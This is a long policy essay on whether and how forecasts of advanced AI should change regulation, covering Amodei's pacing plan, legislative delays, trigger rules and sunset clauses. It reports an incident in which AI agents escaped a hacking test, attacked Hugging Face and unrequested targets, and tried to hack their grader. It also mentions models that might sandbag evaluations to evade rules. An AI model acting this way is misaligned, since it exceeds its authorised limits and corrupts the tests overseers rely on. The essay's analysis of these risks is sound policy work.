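In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

On the illustrative forecast with a four-year median, a company rule that takes three months to adopt has a 96% chance of being in time, while a law that takes seven years has a 30% chance. The law would have to do more than three times as much good to be the better use of effort. But a company can quickly drop its own rule, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

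Few people say publicly that legislation isn't worth attempting. Amodei himself wants companies to agree on safety standards "in parallel with the regulatory route", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. That view seems to circulate in private. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes safety audits. His *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* describes dozens of influential people at AI companies and in government who want to leave the problem for another year, because they think Congress is broken or that nothing happens before an election. Brundage agrees that Congress is broken, but thinks this attitude helps keep it that way.

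Executive action is faster than legislation, but companies can lobby a president too. A draft of Trump's June 2026 order on frontier AI would have given the government 90 days to review new models, but the signed order allows 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who says Trump put off signing the tougher version after industry objected.

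### Brundage's deadline

In *Time's Up for AI Policy*, published in December 2024 on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, Brundage argued that people should work on policy immediately. He thought that within a few years companies would almost certainly build AI that beats humans in nearly every cognitive domain. He expected decisions made in the next few months to shape how governments controlled it, so he wanted anyone who could help to do so then rather than plan to have an effect several years later.

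By the end of 2025, he wanted:

- comprehensive AI regulation in the United States
- many more government AI experts with security clearances
- much better safety practices at AI companies
- significant progress in international talks on military AI.

His top priority was security, because governments can't control a model once someone has stolen the files that contain it. He also thought that there was no time for thousands more papers about the immediate steps, and that researchers should save their fundamental thinking for after superhuman AI exists.

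The deadline was very ambitious. California took 12 months to pass a disclosure law, and that was its second attempt. In early 2026 Brundage wrote that America was far behind his goal and had lost much of 2025. He thought all of that year's AI regulations had fatal flaws. California's SB 53 makes companies publish a safety policy but doesn't require a good one. New York's RAISE Act will require a detailed policy, but the policy can still be bad. The EU's AI Act requires more, but he feared that American pressure could weaken its enforcement.

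Brundage now thinks governments can at best "80/20" the problem, removing 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort they would have made if AI were advancing more slowly. He would concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes: an AI-enabled biological weapon that kills billions, AI systems taking over, and permanent global dictatorship. He expects that governments won't prevent some lesser disasters, such as a cruel economic transition or terrorist attacks that kill thousands.

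The shortage of qualified auditors is one example. He argues that if states had required audits earlier, the profession might have grown large enough by the end of 2026 to check hundreds of AI companies for every kind of risk. Given the shortage, he thinks auditors should cover a few dozen companies at most and a narrow set of dangers. He agrees that the 70th most capable company may soon be dangerous, but he isn't sure auditors will manage to check even the top seven.

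He had urged legislators to build on the California and New York laws, and later in 2026 Illinois did so by adding annual audits, though these don't start until 2028. He had also hoped for a federal compromise before the November elections, but Congress didn't pass one.

Rushing can produce bad laws. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, urges immediate action but also warns that the AI Act may have been premature and could commit the EU to rules that don't fit how AI develops. Brundage would probably answer that a narrow law aimed at the worst risks has less room for this kind of error. That is a reason to favour triage even for readers who doubt his timeline.

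### Measures that governments might regret

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered how far near dates should change policy. Clark, in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter from March 2025, wrote that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, and worried that it might come in late 2026 or 2027. Until then he had advocated only measures that he thought would help whether it came in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

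- building up independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI
- monitoring the economy, so that governments can see changes caused by AI
- investing in chip manufacturing and electricity generation
- investing more in the security of leading AI companies.

Clark called these "no regret" actions. He thought they would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI came within two years. He named three stronger measures, each of which would have a serious downside if powerful AI came late.

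| Measure | Benefit if AI is near | Cost if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme security at AI companies | Makes hacking and insider threats less likely | Makes life miserable for staff and slows progress; companies may later abandon strict security because they found it onerous |
| Mandatory testing by third parties before release | Replaces tests that companies run voluntarily | Adds friction to development; may provoke a backlash like the one against California's SB 1047 |
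| Public demonstrations of specific misuse | Convinces policymakers that the danger is close | Makes people ignore later warnings if the harm never comes |

Whatever the timeline, demonstrations also risk giving ideas to people who want to misuse AI. Clark wrote that these questions had no obvious answers and needed a wider discussion, and he didn't recommend any of the three outright.

A rough calculation shows that the same testing rule could be worth adopting on one forecast but not on another. Suppose the rule does only good if AI comes soon and only harm if it comes late. It is worth adopting if the chance of early arrival times the good is larger than the chance of late arrival times the harm. Ord gives transformative AI a 1-in-5 chance of arriving within five years, so on his forecast the good has to be more than four times the harm. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast gives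 a 35–65% chance before 2028, which lowers the minimum good required to between about half and twice the harm.

The harm could also last a long time, because laws often outlive the reasons for them. A testing rule written for an emergency in 2027 might still be slowing developers in 2045. An expiry date would limit this harm, but it would also make it easy for opponents to end the rule if advanced AI arrived only a few years later than forecast.

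### Buying time

If lawmaking can't be sped up, governments or companies could try to slow AI development. On the four-year-median forecast, a one-year delay that starts immediately would give a law that takes seven years a 0.35 chance of being in time, up from 0.30, because advanced AI could arrive in only six of those seven years.

| Delay to advanced AI | One-year measure | Three-year measure | Seven-year law |
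|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 4 weeks | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 months | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 2 years | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 5 years | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

A one-year delay in advanced AI helps most with measures that are nearly ready. A slow law needs a delay of several years to have a good chance of being ready in time. A law that takes seven years would gain as much from a one-year pause starting in its fifth year as from one starting now, since it would face six years of risk either way, but measures finished by then would gain nothing from the later pause.

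Short delays matter more to people who think advanced AI is imminent. Suppose there is a 35–65% chance that it arrives before 2028, spread evenly over the 13 months from the start of December 2026. Delaying its arrival by five months would then add 13–25 percentage points to the chance that the Illinois audits begin in time.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that a group called Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development. The group's director says a pause would give Congress enough time to write good legislation. But unless companies stop voluntarily or the president finds a way to make them, Congress would first have to pass a law requiring the pause.

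### Amodei's extra year or two

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, partly because of an attack that summer. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, a swarm of its AI agents broke out of the task and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. His other reason was that AI had been speeding up AI research since about that summer.

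Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time to make AI safer. So he values delay mainly for technical research, though he also wants more time for public debate. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a lot from them.

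His plan has three steps: independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, joint limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models throughout.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), a follow-up essay, makes the plan more specific. It proposes federal legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. Under one such limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60–90 days before using it to help build later ones.

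The AI Futures Project estimated how long this would delay advanced AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, generously assumes that the waiting period begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. In the group's simulations, the median delay is about two months for AI that fully automates AI research and 3.5–5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, though the results vary widely. So even if Congress adopted this proposal within weeks, the delay would probably be under six months, well short of "a year or two". Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period, however, and his other proposed limits on the pace might add to the delay.

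### Objections to slowing down

A slowdown would be hard to enforce because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not what its researchers are doing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem by watching the research itself. Amodei also admits that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Enforcement is harder across borders. CFG points out that satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what kind of model someone is training there.

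**Competition with China.** Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead.

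The force of this objection depends on how long the delay has to be. If a year or two is enough, the United States may be able to delay alone without losing its lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown for both countries. If China refused, American companies would resume development, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

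One objection to slowing AI development is that it would delay the benefits. Amodei has personal reasons to take this seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. Suppose safe advanced AI would bring a hundred years of roughly equal benefits, and a catastrophe would destroy them all. A one-year delay would then lose about 1% of the total, so it would be worth it if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 percentage point. Even so, some people whom AI might have saved would die during that year. The delay would also do little good if no one used the year well, for example if safety research made no progress.

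### What companies did

By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had promised to do the same. This took under three months, less time than any of the laws took. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi says he thinks the companies are giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. In *AI #195*, he calls OpenAI's evaluators "somewhat embedded".

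Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period, of 14 days rather than 60–90. Lifland estimates that observing it throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of white-collar work by about four. He calls this "non-negligible" and useful practice. In his model, delaying a large training run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

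Olle Häggström, a long-standing critic of the race to build advanced AI, was much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines that once AI starts improving itself, it needs six more generations of models to become extremely dangerous. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 12 weeks. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

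OpenAI suggested a way to measure the pace of progress, according to Zvi in *AI #196*. It published figures on how much its models had improved at predicting text during training, and asked other companies to do the same. Such figures could help evaluators enforce a limit if companies ever agree on one.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in November, and Anthropic went public. None of this breaks Amodei's pledge, which allowed training to continue, but the releases show little sign of slowing. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps a separate one for its real decisions. This supports Brundage's complaint that a law requiring companies to publish a policy doesn't make them follow a good one.

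Amodei writes that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules than any federal law. He also now supports mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Twenty months earlier, his co-founder Clark had worried about regretting that measure, among others.

### What governments did

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The federal government responded within months, but almost nothing it did required AI companies to change their behaviour.

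| Federal response | Time after the disclosure | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 2 days to introduction | None yet; in committee in late November |
| Incident-reporting hotline with China | About 2 months | Shares information; limits nothing |
| White House accord with AI companies | About 10 weeks | Voluntary |
| First meeting of the Super Intelligence Force | 12 weeks | Discussed no new rules |
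| Justice Department task force | 15 weeks to announcement | Coordinates enforcement of existing law |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. The department would have only 90 days to write the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began during a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Committees exist partly to catch such mistakes, which is one reason legislation is slow.

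The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord with Trump in September. AP describes it as focused on voluntary steps, such as internal and external safety audits, although it did not rule out future regulation. The administration then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027. It commissioned a report on AI risks and began planning a system for companies to report incidents. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but Stan reports no new penalty.

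The Justice Department's task force focuses mainly on misuse by foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

CFG had suggested that meaningful cooperation between the great powers might become possible only after serious incidents. The hotline with China fits that idea, since it came within about two months of the disclosure. But it is much less than the joint slowdown Lifland wants.

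The administration acted quickly and with legal force on chips. On 29 October the press reported on a scandal involving Nvidia and a customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that eighteen days later the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Officials may have been preparing the rule already, but it is still the best evidence from these months that executive action can bind companies within weeks. Commerce already had the legal power to issue the rule, as it did with the 2022 chip controls, but no agency had similar power over how American companies test their models.

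None of the three state laws was a response to the attack, since even the Illinois legislature had already passed its bill in May. States could respond in 2027. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a bill earlier in 2026 that would require safety protocols and incident reports, and he plans to reintroduce it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia opposes a federal proposal to block state rules for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI". At California's pace, a state bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028.

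Congress had passed no AI safety law by early December. Legislators were circulating bills that would require federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation or incident reports. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed permanently banning superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could pass or whether federal rules should override state ones.

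Public opinion may help policy work, since 64% of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. Clark had worried that advocates who staged demonstrations of misuse would lose credibility if the harm never came, but real incidents have now supported part of their argument. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at Brundage's institute, told AP she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

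The uncertainty comes from the Democrats' need for Republican votes. From January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, so they will need four Republican senators to pass most bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

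## If advanced AI is far off, is it better to wait?

Someone who expects advanced AI in the 2040s has time for several Congresses to debate a law. They might even prefer a law written in 2035, when legislators would know more about what AI does.

This choice is hard because a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows what harm it will do. The British academic David Collingridge described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), with the car as one of his examples. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Nobody then could have written sensible rules about smog, and by the time people understood smog, they had built cities around cars. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct later.

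### A rule that might be wrong

Suppose a legislature is considering a licensing rule for AI developers. There is a 60% chance that the rule is right and would prevent 10 units of harm in each of the next two five-year periods, and a 40% chance that it is wrong and would cause 10 units of harm in each period by holding back useful products. After five years, everyone will know whether the rule is right.

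| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, repeal impossible | 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 | 4 |
| Adopt now, repeal free | 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 | 8 |
| Wait five years, then adopt only if right | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |

The permanent rule does more good than harm on average, but waiting is still better because the legislature avoids ten years of a bad rule. If the rule is easier to repeal, at a cost of less than 5, adopting it now is better. Freitas-Groff finds that laws often stay in force for decades, whatever voters currently want, which is therefore a reason to be cautious about passing them early.

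Acting now can be better than waiting if the harm is irreversible. Suppose that, if the danger is real, there is a 50% chance that harm starting in the first five years can't be stopped later. For example, a developer might publish a dangerous model and thousands of people might copy it. Waiting is then worth only 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3, so even the permanent rule is better. The break-even point is a one-in-three chance of irreversible harm. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2045 would probably put the chance for the next five years well below that, while someone who expects it in 2029 might put it much higher.

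Waiting also makes a policy less likely to be in time. On the two illustrative forecasts from earlier, starting work five years later cuts that chance by 58% if the median is 4 years away and by 13% if it is 24 years away. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the law at least 2.4 times as good on the first forecast, or about 16% better on the second. Five years of extra knowledge could easily provide a 16% improvement.

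### What economic models find

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. The technology makes output grow faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology won't be able to switch back. In their model, a sector should adopt the technology only when

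yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss

- μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster will ever happen.
- λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen.
- η is the chance that the sector can't switch back afterwards.
- The loss is the value of the output the sector gives up, plus the lasting damage.

If every sector could always switch back, η would be 0 and there would be no reason to hold off. Otherwise it is best to adopt the technology gradually, because each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is dangerous. This learning can be slow. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology causes a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous is still 27%.

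Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster can justify slower adoption, at least after an initial period, if more capable systems would do more damage in a disaster. Companies will adopt the technology too quickly if others bear some of that damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If governments can't set such taxes, they can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

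In this model, governments have to regulate early to delay the technology. The result depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger over time, no matter how little they use the technology.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replaces that assumption. In its two-period model, people discover harms only by using AI, and the more they use it in the first period, the more likely they are to find out. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if harmful, damage of 2, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period.

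| Chance that AI is harmful | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full | Full |
| 50% | Full | Half |
| 60% | Full | None |
| 70% | None | None |

At 60%, AI does more harm than good on average. If people can stop using it, they should still try it, because they can drop it if it proves harmful and keep the benefits if it doesn't. If they can't stop, they shouldn't start. (These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's model. The threshold printed in his January 2024 manuscript for the reversible case has a sign error.)

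There is evidence for both ways of learning. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that chatbots' flattery of users had harmful effects that surprised most observers, while the AI election manipulation many people predicted had not materialised by 2025. Researchers would probably not have learned either fact from laboratory tests alone. But they can test whether a model would help someone build a weapon without releasing the model.

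In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks while they can still limit the damage. The approach works much less well for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to apply the lesson. Small experiments can also go wrong, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model.

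### The "normal technology" case

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case against drastic intervention in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly but slowly, because however quickly AI improves, companies still have to turn it into products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold over decades. He and Kapoor think governments should worry less about how fast companies develop AI, because people can influence its effects when they decide how to use it.

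This argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They propose resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, governments could help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software, or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

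Kapoor and Narayanan have a precedent in cybersecurity. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders used these tools to fix their own systems instead of banning the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that teenagers could bring down major websites for a time in the early internet, and they don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth either.

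They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it:

- restricts activity because of harm that people expect but haven't yet seen
- puts the burden on companies that build a tool, instead of the people who misuse it
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through emergency powers.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

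Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that limiting access to powerful AI would work for long. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay wide access by only a few months unless governments kept tightening them. If a technical breakthrough then made dangerous models cheap to train, a society that had relied on restrictions would have no other defence.

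"AI as Normal Technology" still calls for governments to start immediately on measures such as early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. It also cautiously supports encouraging competition and open models, even though these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and says policymakers should be ready to change course if the evidence changes. It predicts that pressure for extraordinary measures will grow if governments don't invest in resilience.

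Some of their technical predictions now look wrong. In 2025 they thought AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, but by late 2026 AI systems matched or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. They also thought researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly with AI's help, makes that harder to believe. The Hugging Face attack is more direct evidence against their view that risks arise when AI is deployed. Slow adoption may still delay AI's effects on jobs, but it is a weak reason to delay rules about what companies do inside their laboratories.

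Narayanan and Kapoor reject the kind of calculation used above. They argue that forecasters have neither a record of similar past events nor a precise model from which to estimate AI risk, so their numbers are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. That is a good reason not to restrict people's freedom on the basis of one forecast. The calculations still help show which assumptions favour waiting, and a legislature that does nothing also relies on some of those assumptions.

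### Choosing what to regulate

In *A Moving Target*, Leicht gives a more practical reason to hold off on comprehensive laws: nobody knows what kind of AI they should cover. He wrote it in July 2025, just after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. When legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act, they based them partly on how much computation goes into training a model. Soon afterwards, developers began getting better results by letting models compute for longer while answering a question, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Leicht thinks SB 1047's thresholds would have had the same problem within a year.

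He considers several ways to predict the next change and doesn't trust any of them. Investment in computing is a weak predictor because the same chips can run many kinds of AI. Outsiders may not hear about a research breakthrough until it is in a product. Job losses and economic growth are easier to measure, but by the time they show what AI can do, it may be too late to regulate it well.

That last point is also an argument against waiting. Ord argues similarly in Forethought that uncertainty about AI timelines is very unlikely to clear until the events are happening, when governments will have time only for crude, hurried responses. In the licensing example, waiting was worth 6 because the legislature was certain to know the answer after five years. If it learns nothing, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, half as much as adopting even a permanent rule immediately. Waiting is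 better than the permanent rule only if the legislature has more than a 50% chance of learning the answer.

Ord mainly discusses when transformative AI will arrive. Legislators can learn other useful things without knowing the date, such as which tests work and which companies follow their own safety policies, so waiting can still improve the details of a rule.

For years, Britain took what *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes as a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. In 2016 a parliamentary committee wanted more study before regulation, and in 2018 another called many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality". After ChatGPT appeared, the government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 but still passed no law on the development of the most advanced AI. The government elected in 2024 promised one, but its September 2026 update on AI listed no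 such bill. By waiting, Britain avoided the rewrites that the AI Act went through, and the institute has given it expertise it would need to write a law. But a legislature also has to act once it knows enough. If there is only a 50% chance that it will, the value of waiting in the example falls from 6 to 3.

### Preparing too early or too late

Many people argue that it is better to prepare early because preparing too late does far more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues consider both cases in their RAND report. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that began in the 2020s will have spent money early on technical staff and ways to test AI, which would be useful anyway.

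Premature regulation does harm too, and the harm is harder to see because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Rules can also favour large companies that can afford lawyers, discourage open models, and hinder the use of AI for defence. Nuclear power may be an example of such harm. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) think that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that more plants would have prevented. Sarma and colleagues add that the argument from possible catastrophe, taken far enough, can justify almost any spending on precautions.

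They conclude that governments should favour measures that help in many possible futures, and that lacking a way to test dangerous AI when it is needed would be far worse than building one too soon. They don't estimate how much harm either mistake would do. Their conclusion is convincing for testing and expertise, which are cheap and restrict nobody, but much less so for a licensing system, where an unnecessary rule could do damage for decades.

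Sarma and colleagues would increase support for workers only when job losses appear, but governments have to build the systems to deliver it years earlier.

Winter and Bullock take a similar middle course. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to hire experts, set up secure ways to test models, and give agencies flexible legal powers. This preparation takes years, so a government that starts only once the danger is obvious will probably be too late. They also warn against guessing how a technology will develop. For example, personal computers made Congress's 1992 law on home audio recording mostly obsolete almost immediately.

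They would spend almost unlimited public money on this preparation. They argue that the stakes would justify funding a measure even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost anything. Governments would also still have to decide which measures to fund first. Preparation also needs some legislation. An agency can hire experts under its existing powers, but in America only Congress can give it the power to make a company submit a model for testing.

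### Trigger rules

Legislators adopt a trigger rule now, but it takes effect, or becomes stricter, only when a specified warning sign appears. This seems to solve Collingridge's problem, because legislators can agree on the response early and companies bear the cost only if the danger becomes real. Such a rule needs a sign, someone to measure it, a response, and enough time to respond between the sign and the danger.

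Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described the idea in his 2024 paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. In one of his examples, if an AI model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users can't easily get that help from it. AI companies' safety frameworks work in much the same way.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider plans based on long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Both would be hard to measure in a way that everyone accepts. Even with researchers inside Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for the company's speed-up, and critics such as Naam doubt that success on test projects carries over to real ones.

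Companies have the best information about their own models, but they may not want to share a result that would bring regulation. Leicht worries that a company could make a model do badly on a test so that a rule wouldn't apply. The model itself might also manipulate the result. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, tried to hack the program that graded them. Outside evaluators with enough access reduce the risk that companies will hide or manipulate results. Leicht thinks letting an expert panel decide instead would leave companies unsure when the rule might apply.

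One way to miss fewer warning signs is to act when nobody can rule out the danger, though this causes more false alarms. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before determining whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. False alarms are acceptable if the response is extra security on one product, but much less so if it is a national halt to AI development.

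Even a sign that everyone notices may come too late. Suppose a rule has to be in force before AI can complete month-long projects, and the trigger is AI completing week-long ones. A month is about four weeks, so the time available to put the rule in force is the time it takes for the length of project AI can complete to double twice.

| Time for project length to double | Warning | New disclosure law, 12 months | Audits already in law, 18 months to prepare |
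|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | Too late | Too late |
| 8 months | 16 months | In time | Too late |
| 12 months | 24 months | In time | In time |

The lags come from California's SB 53 and, roughly, from the time between the governor's signature and the first audits in Illinois. Passing a law in advance removes the legislative delay, but auditors still need training and companies still need to prepare. A trigger rule works better if a government pays for that preparation before the sign appears. If someone has an 80% chance of noticing the sign, and the response then has a 50% chance of being fast enough, the rule works 40% of the time.

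Sarma and colleagues advise against making these signs into automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and quickly mastered tests that researchers designed to last for years, yet no single achievement changed policy much. People disagree about what a result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that legislators can't foresee. Sarma and colleagues would use the signs to prompt a fresh assessment. That avoids automatically triggering the wrong response, but it brings back the delay that a trigger rule is meant to remove. An automatic rule makes most sense for a modest response that an agency can quickly reverse, with larger decisions left to legislators.

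Leicht also sees a political problem, because voters give legislators little credit for a law that does nothing for years and may never do anything. In 2025, the European Commission proposed a trigger for the AI Act's high-risk duties. The duties would start a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines in case they weren't. EU legislators passed a law with fixed dates instead.

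### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. In the licensing example, it would remove a bad rule without a repeal, but legislators might fail to renew a good one. If the chance of that failure is n, adopting the rule with an expiry date is worth 8 − 6n, compared with 6 for waiting and 4 for a permanent rule. A temporary rule is therefore better than waiting if the chance of losing a good rule is below one in three, and better than a permanent rule if it is below two in three.

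Congress has let some laws with expiry dates lapse and has renewed others. In 1994 it banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, then let the ban lapse in 2004. Several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act also had expiry dates, but Congress extended them repeatedly. An AI rule with determined opponents and a narrow majority behind it looks more like the weapons ban.

A law with a scheduled review stays in force if nobody acts, which protects a good rule but also keeps a bad one. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. A review can correct a list or a threshold fairly easily, especially where a regulator can make the change itself, as in New York.

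## When should disagreement about dates change what is done?

To decide which policy to support, people have to make several judgements besides forecasting when advanced AI will arrive, and they can disagree about any of them.

| Judgement | Example of a disagreement |
|---|---|
| Milestone | One official prepares for AI that can help design a pathogen, another for AI that replaces office workers |
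| Date | One forecaster's median is 4 years away, another's is 24 |
| Speed of change afterwards | One expects AI that does AI research to improve very rapidly, another expects shortages of real-world data to slow it |
| Size of the risk | One thinks a catastrophe is likely, another thinks nobody can estimate the chance |
| Lag | One expects a law to take two years, another expects seven |
| Leverage | One thinks work does most good if AI comes early, another if it comes late |
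| Values | One puts security first, another puts new products first |

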